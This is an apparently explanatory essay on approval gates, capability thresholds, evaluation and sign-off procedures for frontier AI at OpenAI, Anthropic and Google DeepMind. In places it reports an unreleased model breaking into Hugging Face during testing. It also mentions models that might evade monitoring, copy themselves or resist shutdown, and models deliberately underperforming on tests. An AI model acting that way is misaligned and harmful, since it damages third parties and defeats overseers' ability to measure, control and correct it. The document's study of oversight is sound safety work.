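# Approval gates and escalation thresholds for AI deployment, and what to do when safety evidence is missing

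## What is an approval gate, and what does an escalation threshold do?

An approval gate is a point that an AI system may not pass until a named person or body has approved it based on stated evidence. An escalation threshold is a condition that sends a decision to someone with more authority, or triggers a required action, as soon as people find or suspect that it has been met. Developers of the most capable AI models use both, and an organisation that only buys AI products can set its own.

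Thresholds and gates often work as a pair. A company might set a threshold that sends any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon to a senior safety committee, and a gate that keeps customers from using the model until the committee agrees. But a threshold can also require an action without blocking use of the model. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the top level of danger on its scale for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, where its rule had previously covered only training and evaluation. The extra monitoring was required, but it did not by itself stop anyone from using the model.

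### Where a gate can stand

Suppose a company is training a new model called Heron. Heron is the system under review, which people must decide whether to approve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Heron can pass through the same ones.

In research, Heron learns first from a large amount of text and later by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards it for getting tasks right. By that later stage, Heron may be running code and using tools, so a gate is needed inside training because the model can do harm before anyone has decided to use it for anything. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning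 one of the most capable of its day.

Next the company's own staff start to use Heron, perhaps as an agent that writes their software. There is reason to put a gate before this internal deployment too, because a model can do harm before its public release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. A gate at public release would have come too late to prevent that breach.

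Public release is the gate most people picture. It doesn't change what Heron can do, but it gives far more people access, including some who mean harm. The company can release Heron in stages, starting with a few customers it has vetted. It can also publish Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which cannot be undone because nobody can recall the copies.

A gate can close again after release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, the company records why it finds a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Any such condition would make a good trigger for a fresh decision. If Heron got a new tool, for example, or users found a way round its protections, the old approval would lapse until somebody renewed it.

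A more dangerous model may have to pass an approval gate earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

### The five parts of a gate

Every gate has a trigger, required evidence, a decider, a set of possible decisions and a default action. The table lists these for Heron's public release and for a real case, the large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI was holding back in August 2026.

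| Part | What it settles | Heron's public release | OpenAI's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the gate applies | The company plans to offer Heron to customers | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that Astra might be critically capable at hacking |
| Required evidence | What the decider must see | Tests of Heron's dangerous abilities and of the protections around it | Smaller training runs and evaluations, to check behaviour and safeguards |
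| Decider | Who can open the gate | A named executive, with advice from a safety group | OpenAI named nobody in its announcement |
| Available decisions | What the decider may choose | Approve, approve with conditions, hold, withdraw | Hold, as of 18 August |
| Default action | What happens if the evidence is absent, late or inconclusive | Heron stays unreleased | The run stays on hold |

The evidence a gate requires has to be stated early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work in risk management, in which people set the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then identify and analyse the risks, and only then compare the results with the criteria. The order matters because a team that sets its criteria after seeing the results can choose criteria that those results just meet.

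Of the four decisions, approval with conditions leaves the most room for judgement. For example, Heron might be released only to vetted customers, or without the ability to run code. A hold means the team must gather more evidence. Withdrawal means dropping the plan or revoking an approval already in force.

The default action is the easiest part to forget, because people who write the rules tend to assume the evidence will arrive on time. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In an October 2024 entry, it admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Its teams had used the extra days to improve the tests, and Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that nobody would have to rush. The lapse was small, but the deadline had passed without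 results, and in that situation staff need to know, without having to argue about it, whether work continues or stops.

### Gates and alerts

An alert notifies people that something may be wrong but doesn't block anything. If everyone on duty is asleep, the system carries on after an alert, but at a gate it waits.

Real arrangements can fall in between. OpenAI described one in August 2026, for training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that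 the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This design sets the burden of proof as a gate does, since doubt leads to a stop, but its timing is that of an alert. The activity can continue while the teams investigate, for about an hour if both steps take their full half-hour, and a person still has to pause it. An hour may be fast enough if a model has found a way to cheat on its training tasks, but it seems long if the model is copying data out of somebody's network. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work itself uses. The drawback of a gate is that a system that may be harmless sits idle while it waits for approval.

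### What the decider has to weigh

The policy governing Heron's release probably contains a capability threshold, which is an escalation threshold defined by what a model can do. A common example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Testers check whether Heron can do that, and their result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they make to draw out the most the model can do. If they make too little effort, the model may score low even though it has the capability. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might get a model to do once they have it.

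The testers are usually trying to rule out a danger, which means showing with enough confidence that Heron has not crossed the threshold. If Heron fails a hard, well-run test, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability. But a good score shows only that Heron can do well on that test, which may be a poor stand-in for a laboratory or a live network. OpenAI makes the same point about its own evaluations, and brings in outside experts and more expensive studies to check what the scores mean. Failing to rule out a danger therefore leaves open whether the danger exists.

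If the testers cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. It trains Heron to refuse certain requests, monitors how customers use it, limits who has access and protects the weights from theft. The decider is approving the risk that remains, called the residual risk. OpenAI's rule is that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, noted in its March edition that the field had no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, and no clear framework for working it out.

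The team can present all this most fully in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given context". The context matters because an argument that Heron is safe for drafting emails does not show that it is safe to leave unattended in charge of a company's servers. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training, and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

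### Where the practice came from

Engineers held go/no-go reviews long before AI companies existed. Before a rocket launch, the people responsible for each system report in turn whether it is ready, and one "no-go" can hold the countdown. METR proposed something comparable for AI in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the most notable element was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023,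 graded models from low to critical risk. Under the rules that METR quotes from it, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after accounting for safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the strongest part of the pledge, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below agreed thresholds. Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework. It is a published document in which a developer links capability thresholds to safeguards and to decisions on development and release. In the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR counted twelve companies with one. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.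 Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, was the only one with neither.

The 2023 wording is a poor guide to what the companies now promise. OpenAI issued a second version of its framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise it again. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which it calls a "comprehensive rewrite", in February 2026. By May it had reached version 3.3. METR's count predates version 3.0.

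### Two hard questions

A gate closes only if somebody notices the trigger and reports it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to its staff underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, but raising the alarm would then depend on systems much like the ones under suspicion.

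In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had it. Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in February 2026 with a threshold for automated AI research. It had concluded that its newest model fell below the threshold, but being confident of this was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. If tests keep getting less able to show clearly that a model is below a threshold as models improve, the default action for missing evidence will decide more and more cases.

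## How is a feared harm turned into a threshold that can be measured?

Because a company cannot test whether Heron would cause thousands of deaths, it tests something earlier in the causal chain, such as whether Heron can tell an amateur why a virus culture keeps dying. To choose that test, the company first writes a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm and what help they would need. From the threat model, it derives a capability threshold. It then picks a test of the capability and a score that triggers escalation.

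### From a harm to a score

OpenAI's work on biological weapons shows each step from harm to threshold. The harm is an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In the threat model, people with only a basic technical background make a weapon of a known kind. The High threshold restates this as a capability of the AI model, the ability to give such people meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.

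OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesises that one of the main obstacles now stopping these people is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the kind learned at the bench and rarely written down. OpenAI therefore tests whether models can troubleshoot lab work. One of its four tests for this consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. When 36 virology experts took the test, they averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that to 31% and uses it as the score at which a model may have reached the threshold.

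The 31% is roughly what a strong virologist scores, not a figure calculated from a number of deaths. It is relevant to weapons risk only if OpenAI is right about what stops amateurs. If they mostly fail because they can't get the materials, a model could pass every troubleshooting test and add little danger. The thresholds are also only loosely linked to the original harm. In the framework it wrote for Californian and European regulators, OpenAI starts from a far smaller harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, yet its upper two tiers for biological weapons use the same wording as High and Critical.

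Some harms never get a threshold. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the harm is new compared with what people could do in 2021, the harm is immediate or irremediable, and the capability can be measured. The last condition is practical, but it means that a dangerous capability can lack a threshold because nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on a separate research list because it considers the threat model not yet mature enough.

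### Compute, capability, outcome or risk

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compares capability with three other things a threshold can refer to.

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. It is easy to understand and check, and more computation has generally meant more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses small dangerous models and makes evaluators examine many large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute at best as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, which seems right.

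Risk thresholds, at the other extreme, address what people care about more directly than any other kind. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and an AI developer could in principle do the same for deaths per year. But regulators have long records and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little history to go on and expect new kinds of failure. Someone would also have to decide how many expected deaths are tolerable, which isn't a question for engineers alone.

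Capability thresholds are the usual compromise because they are closer to the danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. But they leave out the setting. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if anyone can use it anonymously, and less dangerous if defenders got it six months earlier.

To set an outcome threshold, developers list catastrophes and the scenarios that lead to them, then ask whether a model would make one of those scenarios possible. Meta took this approach. According to a comparison of the policies in force in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Meta's rule was to withhold a model that gave significant help towards a scenario, and to stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" it. Because the scenarios are fairly stable, evaluators don't have to treat every skill with a peaceful use as a threat. The word "uniquely"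 is a problem, because once one developer has released a model that enables a catastrophe, the next model to do so is no longer unique.

A threshold with a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. Elon Musk's company xAI had some of the few numerical limits in the institute's comparison. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. They also had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met that limit. The institute objected that xAI had not tied either number to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

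### The wording now in force

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and it restated its Critical threshold for hacking in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and was still at that version at the start of December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and work out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it.

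In the table, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removing the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Whether a test attack succeeds | Which targets are reasonably hardened, and which flaws matter |
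| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Unaided, finding zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks on them; or planning and carrying out a novel attack from a broad goal | Working exploits, and how often a person stepped in | How many systems are "many", and what is novel |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress because of automation | Running costs, and capability scores over time | Whether models could do the whole job, and how fast progress would have been without them |
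| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Success in test attacks | How much extra harm would follow |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The pace of progress | What counts as substantial, and what caused it |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, automation level 1 | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Costs | Whether the automation is complete |

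In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that are so good at stealth and at working out their own situation that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because this second level is defined by a risk that can't be ruled out, a model can reach it without anyone showing that the model is dangerous.

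All three companies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because new dangers might then arrive faster than safeguards. They differ considerably on how much acceleration is alarming. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires AI to produce a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Google DeepMind gives no number.

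In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, since twice the work need not produce twice the progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the change. Evaluators can measure the actual rate of progress, but they have to estimate what it would have been without AI help.

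This kind of threshold can also trigger late. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. If the company waited for three months of fivefold progress before acting, it would already have made as much progress as it used to make in fifteen months.

The research thresholds are easier to assess than the misuse ones in one respect. A hacker may work harder than the company's testers to get something dangerous out of a model, but Google DeepMind doubts that any outsider will put much more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own record of progress as evidence. It also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but noted that the framework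 still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute had found no clear mapping from the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies to particular tests or scores.

### Automated tests first, then experts

OpenAI connects scores to thresholds in two stages. Every model covered by its framework first goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive".

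Deep dives are slower and cost more. Experts may attack the model by hand, outside evaluators may run their own tests, or researchers may run a laboratory study of how much the model helps people. OpenAI needs both automated tests and deep dives because it releases models too often to run a laboratory study on each, and automated tests measure only a stand-in for the danger. The final decision is a judgment based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

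In the automated stage, OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could do. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also try further training, since anyone with the weights could do that. The result is only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolding after testing ends. OpenAI adds that longer runs might reveal abilities its tests missed.

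How evaluators score refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra's original score was 63%, below the threshold, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

Indicative thresholds are least certain at the highest capability levels. OpenAI uses four tests of biological design to look for Critical ability, and for three of them it wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult". It chose provisional figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Tests can also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful range, and OpenAI's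 *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on one public hacking benchmark. Tests can also accidentally reveal information that helps models answer. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, models were not meant to be told how many of five candidates were correct, but some versions inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group may close the matter without a deep dive if no automated score reaches its indicative threshold. But if scores are lower bounds on a model's capability, a low score is weak evidence of safety. Skipping the deep dive is then sound only if the indicative threshold is well below the point where danger begins.

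### How low should the trigger be?

An invented example gives a feel for the distance. Say Heron becomes dangerous at a true ability of 60 on some scale. Testing understates ability by 10 points on average, because the testers never draw out everything, and the scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 5. (A model that held back on purpose would widen the gap.)

If Heron's true ability is exactly 60, its scores will centre on 50. A trigger set at 60 would miss it about 98% of the time. To miss it at most 5% of the time, the company has to set the trigger 1.645 standard deviations below 50, which is 50 − 1.645 × 5 = 41.8, or about 42.

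This can cause false alarms. A harmless model with a true ability of 45 will score 35 on average, but about 9% of the time it will exceed the trigger by chance. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Trigger | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance that the harmless model trips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 41.8 | 5% | 9% |
| The company accepts only a 1% chance of a miss | 38.4 | 1% | 25% |
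| Testers average four independent runs | 45.9 | 5% | Almost nil |
| Ability may rise 10 points before the next test | 31.8 | 5% | 74% |
| Testing really understates ability by 20 points, and nobody knows | 41.8 | 64% | Almost nil |

Random noise is a smaller problem than the understatement of a model's ability, because repeating the tests reduces only the noise. If testers misjudge the size of the understatement by 10 points, they will miss the dangerous model nearly two times in three, and they won't be able to tell from their results. Effort is probably better spent on improving elicitation than on more runs.

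The fourth row covers the wait between tests. If Heron could gain 10 points before anyone tests it again, the trigger has to catch it at 50 today, so most alarms from models like the harmless one will be false. Gains of that size happen. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach High.

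Google DeepMind has a version of this trigger. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If progress is faster than its safety buffer allows for, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold when a model sets off an alert but experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level. A company that sets its trigger properly should expect some false alarms, so one false alarm is a poor reason to raise it, although a change could be reasonable if the experts have learned something about the test. In the example, with the trigger raised from 41.8 to 47, the harmless model would almost never set it off, but the chance of missing the dangerous one would rise from 5% to 27%.

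Real evaluators can't do this subtraction because they don't know the score at which danger begins or how much they are underestimating the model's ability.

### How the thresholds have moved

Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer, which required tests to give warning before a model came within a factor of six, in scale, of being dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need proper numbers later. The revised policy dropped the factor of six and asked for informal estimates.

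The same revision introduced the six-month testing interval to give teams time for better tests. In the terms of the example, better tests allow a higher trigger, but a longer wait between tests requires a lower one. The trade may well have been a good one, but outsiders could not check without a figure for the buffer. A year later, OpenAI's hacking scores jumped within three months, half the new interval.

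Anthropic turned its threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now leads to more testing but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

The threshold for automated AI research has moved most. In early February 2026 it still included fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, and the threshold is now set at replacing the entire research staff or doubling the rate of progress. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not count if something else slowed progress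 enough to keep the overall pace level.

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic writes the threshold, measures its own models against it, and rewrites it when measurement becomes awkward. The changes support this criticism, since on both points the company chose the reading that is harder to meet.

The reply is that the early wording was too ambiguous to hold anyone to. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could be read in more than one way. An ambiguous threshold is worse than a high one, because the company can choose the meaning after it has seen the results. Anthropic also justified the July ruling on the grounds that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady pace may continue without accelerating. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing the old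 threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the dangers from models pursuing their own goals, and a separate threshold now covers those dangers.

A filing from November also counts against the charge that Anthropic was rewriting its threshold only to stay below it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. The policy permits that, because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. A company that only wanted to stay below the threshold would probably not have declared it met on the basis of expectations.

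One day before the declaration, Anthropic published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But this is awkward for an approval gate, which holds back a particular system, because the company has crossed a threshold that no released model has.

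I think the reply is right that early thresholds needed rewriting, but the charge is also right about the process, because an outsider who sees only the new text cannot tell whether a change corrected the threshold or weakened it. A company could remedy this with little extra work by publishing its verdicts under both the old and new wording for one round of testing after each change.

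## Who signs off inside an organisation, and who can refuse?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether a model goes ahead once its test results are in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee make that decision together. Both companies also have people who advise on and oversee the decision, but in most cases their refusal does not stop a launch.

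### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives the automated test results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. Staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which gives the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and an estimate of the residual risk.

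The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designated person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can do so without hearing from the group, which cannot "filibuster". The same office appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who objects often could therefore lose the seat within a year.

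The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the appendix does not require anyone to tell the committee before a decision takes effect.

The group has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a sudden change in what OpenAI knows about a model's safety. Its chair works with the chief executive's office on an immediate response. The fast track speeds up the group's advice but doesn't let the group halt anything in the meantime.

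These rules date from April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate legal compliance framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal framework refers readers to Appendix B for details of how deployment decisions work. OpenAI was still judging Astra under the existing version on 1 September, despite the revision promised in August. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

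At OpenAI, the people who supply the safety evidence may have changed more than the rules have. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this, and its spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leads for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks.

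Constantin worried that no single team had the whole picture any more. That could affect sign-off because some dangers come from combinations of capabilities. OpenAI's framework warns that a model good at both hacking and long unsupervised work might evade the company's monitoring, and so damage its ability to track every other risk. If one person assesses hacking and another assesses autonomy, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group has to notice the combined risk.

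### How Anthropic decides

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's own experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and what the company is doing about them. Other staff then check the report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

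After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the staff's criticism. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Including the criticism is a good rule because the directors see what worried the staff as well as what the chief executive concluded.

The board and the Trust normally receive this material but don't have to approve it. They must explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

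According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), decisions under Anthropic's earlier policy went to the board and the Trust before the company moved forward, which at least gave them a chance to object. Under the present wording, the company promises only to tell them promptly after the approval.

They may also see the full argument for a model long after its release, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and not with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the steps for staff criticism and board approval apply to Risk Reports. That leaves the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. The next Risk Report must consider whether Anthropic's decisions to begin using certain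 models internally since the last report still seem reasonable.

The two companies also differ on who can change the rules. Anthropic's board must approve any change to its policy, after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides, both on launches and on changes to the Preparedness Framework. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive can therefore approve a launch and also change the conditions for approval.

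### Advice, veto and notification

A body's power over a launch depends on whether the launch can go ahead after the body says no, and whether it can do so before the body has answered. A body with a veto prevents the launch in both cases, while an adviser cannot prevent it in either. A body with only a right to notification is told of the decision but has no say in it.

The table applies these questions to the two companies' written policies. It leaves out the general powers of a company board, which can usually dismiss a chief executive.

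| Body | Power | It says no, the chief executive says yes | It has not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead |
| OpenAI's board | Reversal | The launch can go ahead until the board reverses it | The launch can go ahead |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Joint approval | The approval is incomplete, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement | The approval is incomplete |
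| Anthropic's board and Trust, normally | Notification | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead |
| Anthropic's board and Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Veto | The launch waits | The launch waits |

Suppose the advisers reviewing Heron find on Thursday that its safeguards are too weak, and the launch is planned for Friday. If they have a veto, they can stop the launch. If they can only advise, the chief executive decides whether to delay, and the temptation to go ahead is strongest when a delay would be most expensive. An advisory body therefore can't enforce an approval gate, because someone else can decide to launch despite its objections. The chief executive can also launch without its advice if it needs another week to read the Safeguards Report.

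Advice can still make a bad decision harder. OpenAI records the group's recommendations and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary, with limits on very sensitive information. A chief executive who overrides the group therefore risks having to explain the decision to staff. The group also has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can therefore make Heron subject to approval, but it can't block that approval.

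What the company has already done limits what reversing a decision can achieve. A board can order the company to withdraw Heron from customers, but it can't recall published weights or undo a break-in that happened while Heron was running inside the company.

The US Defense Department gives senior officials a veto over most weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Under the January 2023 update of its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, these weapons must pass one senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces field them. Three officials must approve at each stage. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary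 for research and engineering. Because all three must approve, the under secretary for policy can refuse a weapon on policy grounds even if it meets the engineering requirements.

The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. One person can therefore open this approval gate, as at OpenAI, but only by invoking that need.

### One signature or two?

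There is a good case for giving the decision to one accountable executive. When several people sign, each can assume that the others read the report carefully, and after a disaster each can blame the others. A senior executive can also get problems fixed, as well as refuse approval. OpenAI's framework makes the same office responsible for launch decisions and for funding the safeguards, so if Heron's protections are too weak, the person who notices can fund better ones.

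A chief executive who signs off on a deployment also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. A delayed launch costs the company money straight away, while the harm from a bad approval may never happen and, if it does, will fall mostly on people outside the company. A second signatory whose pay and career do not depend on the launch can look at the same evidence without that pressure.

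Suppose, for illustration, that each of two signatories would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly refuse a safe one 10% of the time. If the two judge independently, both will approve the dangerous model only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one will refuse the safe model 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring the second signature therefore cuts bad approvals to a fifth and nearly doubles needless delays, which looks like a good trade when the harm would be catastrophic and the delay would last a few weeks.

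A second signature gives no benefit if the second signatory copies the first, because the rate of bad approvals goes back to 20%. Each signatory may also become careless by relying on the other, but this would cancel the whole benefit only if each approved a dangerous model about 45% of the time, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 20%. That would be a large drop in care, so the worry about shared responsibility is probably not enough reason to reject a second signature.

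The more serious worry is that both people may rely on the same Capabilities Report. If the testers have underestimated the model, both are then likely to approve it. Anthropic's second signatory is also an employee, who may find it hard to refuse what the chief executive wants. The members of its Trust are better placed to refuse because they have no financial stake, but the policy calls for their approval only when marginal risk plays a major role.

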